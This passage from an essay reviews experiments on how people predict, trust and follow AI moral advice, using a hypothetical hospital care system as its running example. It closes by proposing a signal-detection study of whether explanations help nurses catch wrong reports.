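| Deontology | Permissible | Pulling a lever isn't inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Saving five lives is better than saving one |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Pulling the lever causes the one person's death |

For each principle, one group read only this explanation, and another read a contrastive version that also explained the verdict on refraining. That made six groups of 37 to 44 people. Everyone then read the footbridge case, in which a man can save five people only by pushing someone in front of the trolley. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, and that neither is. The researchers told them to set aside their own moral views.

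People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than the other groups did, and less likely to approve of refraining. The most informative comparison is between the groups who read the short deontological and the short utilitarian explanations, because the robot gave both the same verdict on the lever and only the reason differed. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, their ratings of pushing differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large, so these people must have learned something from the reason that they couldn't have learned from the verdict.

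The contrastive explanations had no significant advantage. The two differences closest to significance had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out the missing half of the contrast themselves.

It is harder to say how much the explanations helped, because every group received one. Without an explanation, people told that pulling the lever was impermissible might still have guessed that pushing a man was too. The researchers also tested only three simple principles and used only one dilemma to test people's predictions. They acknowledge that a more complicated principle, such as double effect, might itself need explaining.

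The deontological result also depends on participants assuming that the robot's model classified pushing a man off a bridge as inherently bad, because the explanation didn't list the acts in that category. They probably based this assumption on their own moral views, which happened to match the values in the model. A patient who learns that her care system classifies reporting her as "not inherently bad" can't tell whether it classifies informing her family the same way. Explanations of this kind work worst when people and designers disagree about which acts are bad, which is when people most need to predict what the system will do.

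### Advice with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) measured whether people adopt a machine's moral verdict. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and it gave contradictory answers. They showed each participant one of these answers with either the lever or the footbridge case. Of 1,851 recruits, they analysed the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The advice influenced judgments in both cases and reversed the majority's view in the footbridge case. Although 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, they can't all have been right, because the judgments they thought they would have made still varied with the advice they had read.

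In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the arguments led people to accept the advice. They gave 1,269 people a dilemma about sacrificing one person, along with advice that did or didn't include an argument. People accepted the advice no more readily when it came with an argument, whether the researchers attributed the advice to a chatbot or a human moral adviser. In *Justification optional*, the published version, they suggest that advice may simply offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

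The pattern also holds for less dramatic choices. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used cases such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after someone online offers $300. In their third experiment, 663 people gave an answer on a 100-point scale, read a chatbot's recommendation to choose the selfish option, and answered again. When the chatbot restated the facts without giving reasons, answers moved about 7 points towards selfishness. Adding sensible reasons made no significant further difference. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to a recommendation unless something about it is obviously wrong.

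These results reduce the common worry that explanations manipulate people. If reasons add nothing to a recommendation's influence, explaining the recommendation is no more manipulative than stating it alone. But the results also suggest that people don't weigh the reasons much.

However, participants in these experiments could hardly have learned anything new from the reasons they were given. They already knew that five people would die in the footbridge case, and they knew about the extra $100 in the laptop case. On the ward, an explanation can contain facts the nurse doesn't have, such as the estimated risk of relapse or the date on a consent form. The reasons in Krarup and colleagues' experiment also contained new information about how the robot decides, and people used it. So the persuasion experiments are good evidence that arguments from known facts add little, but weak evidence about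 explanations that supply missing facts. They also used advice from models from 2022 to 2024, and newer models may produce better arguments.

### Outcomes, duties and trust

People's trust in an adviser depends partly on the adviser's moral theory. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first two, participants read a dilemma, gave their own view and then saw advice from either a human or an artificial adviser. For a dilemma about killing, the outcome-based advice appealed to the greater good, while the duty-based advice was that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. The wording was the same for human and artificial advisers.

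In the second experiment, with 1,030 people, participants trusted advisers who appealed to duty about 0.4 standard deviations more than those who appealed to outcomes. Much of this gap came from participants disagreeing with the utilitarian advice. After Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants shared the adviser's view, the gap shrank to about 0.1 in dilemmas about killing and disappeared in dilemmas about whether to help strangers or people close to you. Participants trusted artificial advisers nearly 0.3 standard deviations less than human ones, and adjusting for agreement barely changed that.

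In the first experiment, with 1,008 people, participants trusted the utilitarian adviser more when the death was a side effect of saving others, because most of them agreed with it. After adjusting for agreement, however, they trusted the adviser who appealed to duty slightly more.

People also seem to expect machines to be utilitarian. In the last experiment, 377 people compared four advisers, and 48.5% picked the one that always recommended the sacrifice as the most likely to be artificial. Participants most trusted the adviser that always refused, even over one that changed its verdict when the number of lives at stake rose from five to a thousand. A care system might therefore lose some trust by truthfully explaining its exceptions.

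In one study, however, people attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot when the stakes were high, particularly if it gave a utilitarian recommendation, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. But attributing moral agency to a machine doesn't necessarily mean trusting it.

Distrusting a machine doesn't stop people from following it either. In their first experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people identical advice and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher. People rated the philosopher as more trustworthy but followed both equally. In the second, with 490 people, some participants first used a chatbot that gave useless answers, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants rated this chatbot as much less trustworthy than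 the good one, but its advice on the later dilemma influenced them just as much. In two studies with 1,925 people, reported in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) likewise found that how easily ChatGPT swayed people was unrelated to their trust in AI. So a hospital whose nurses say they distrust the care system can't assume that they will overrule it.

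It is less clear whether people are more likely to follow outcome-based or duty-based reasons. In *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), duty-based advice with some explanation reliably changed choices across nine life-and-death dilemmas, while utilitarian advice had little effect. Yet participants in Krügel and colleagues' study readily accepted advice to push the man. The results may differ because advice can't change the minds of people who already agree with it, so its effect depends on what they thought beforehand.

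Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave the same people both kinds of recommendation. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million deaths). The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). When the assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

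Tossell and colleagues call the second recommendation deontological, but both recommendations were about numbers of deaths, and a consequentialist who gives civilian lives more weight could also have made the second. Everyone also received the recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Still, most of the cadets who followed the first recommendation changed their answers again when they heard the opposite one, which is worrying. Anyone who had asked them only after the first recommendation would have concluded that the explanation had convinced them.

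### What different audiences can use

Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems show competing values together, not one after another. This makes sense for an operator who has to choose between them, such as the nurse who can still stop a report. Other audiences can use the same information in different ways. The table divides this information into the forecast of what a report will achieve, the rule that triggered the report and the hospital's reason for having the rule.

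| Audience | Forecast | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | Correct a mistake about her health | Show that the rule doesn't apply to her, or withdraw her consent | Challenge the hospital's purpose |
| The nurse | Compare the estimated risk with the patient's condition | Stop a report that breaks the rule | Notice a case where following the rule defeats its purpose |
| The auditor | Compare forecasts with relapses across many patients | Count violations and test invented cases | Check whether the pattern of reports fits the stated purpose |
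| The public | Decide whether the expected benefits justify the distress | Object before the hospital adopts the rule | Debate whether hospitals should pursue that purpose |

A consequentialist in any of these positions will mostly use the forecast, while a deontologist will mostly use the rule and the reason. How they can use the explanation also depends on what else they know, since patients and auditors tend to notice different mistakes.

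The nurse may also have only a minute to decide, while the auditor may have a month. Chen and colleagues found that people spent less time on explanations that covered only the critical moves, but understood them less well. A short explanation for the nurse could state the estimated risk and whether the patient has consented, leaving the policy's history for the auditor.

An explanation that people can check serves the public much better than one that is only persuasive. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people, including scholars and clergy, to compare GPT-4's ethical advice with that of a *New York Times* columnist. The participants rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose. But a hospital could easily commission a defence of a bad policy that people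 would find just as agreeable.

### Testing whether people catch mistakes

None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helps people find a wrong moral decision. The absurd reasons that Landes and colleagues used come closest, but people can tell that a laptop won't feel insulted without knowing anything about the case. A bad reason can also accompany a good recommendation. If the care system gave a ridiculous reason for reporting a patient who urgently needed help, a nurse who cancelled the report in response would make things worse.

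A better experiment would use mistakes that sound reasonable. Researchers could give nurses 40 invented patient files, each with a decision by the care system to report. In 20 of them, the report would be wrong on any plausible view, because the patient never consented and would gain nothing from it. The researchers would randomly assign the nurses to four groups, which would see the decision alone or with a restatement of the case, a faithful explanation, or a plausible but false explanation. All the nurses could check what they read against the same files.

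The researchers would have to count the correct reports that nurses reject as well as the wrong ones. Psychologists often combine the two in a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong decisions that nurses reject, and F is the share of right decisions that they reject. z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the normal curve. A higher d′ means nurses are better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. The figures below are invented.

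| Possible result | Wrong reports rejected, out of 20 | Right reports rejected, out of 20 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision alone | 10 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Explanation makes nurses more trusting | 6 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Explanation makes nurses more suspicious | 14 | 8 | 0.78 |
| Explanation helps nurses discriminate | 14 | 4 | 1.37 |

Only the last result would show that explanations help. In the third row, nurses catch just as many wrong reports, but only by rejecting more reports of every kind. The nurses should also say what they think is wrong with each report they reject, because they could reject a wrong report by luck, for an irrelevant reason.

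A second round could test each kind of mistake separately. Some files would have an inflated risk of relapse and others would lack a consent form, and each nurse would get either the forecast or the rule. If nurses given the forecast caught the inflated risks but overlooked the missing consent forms, and nurses given the rule did the reverse, the hospital would need to give its nurses both.
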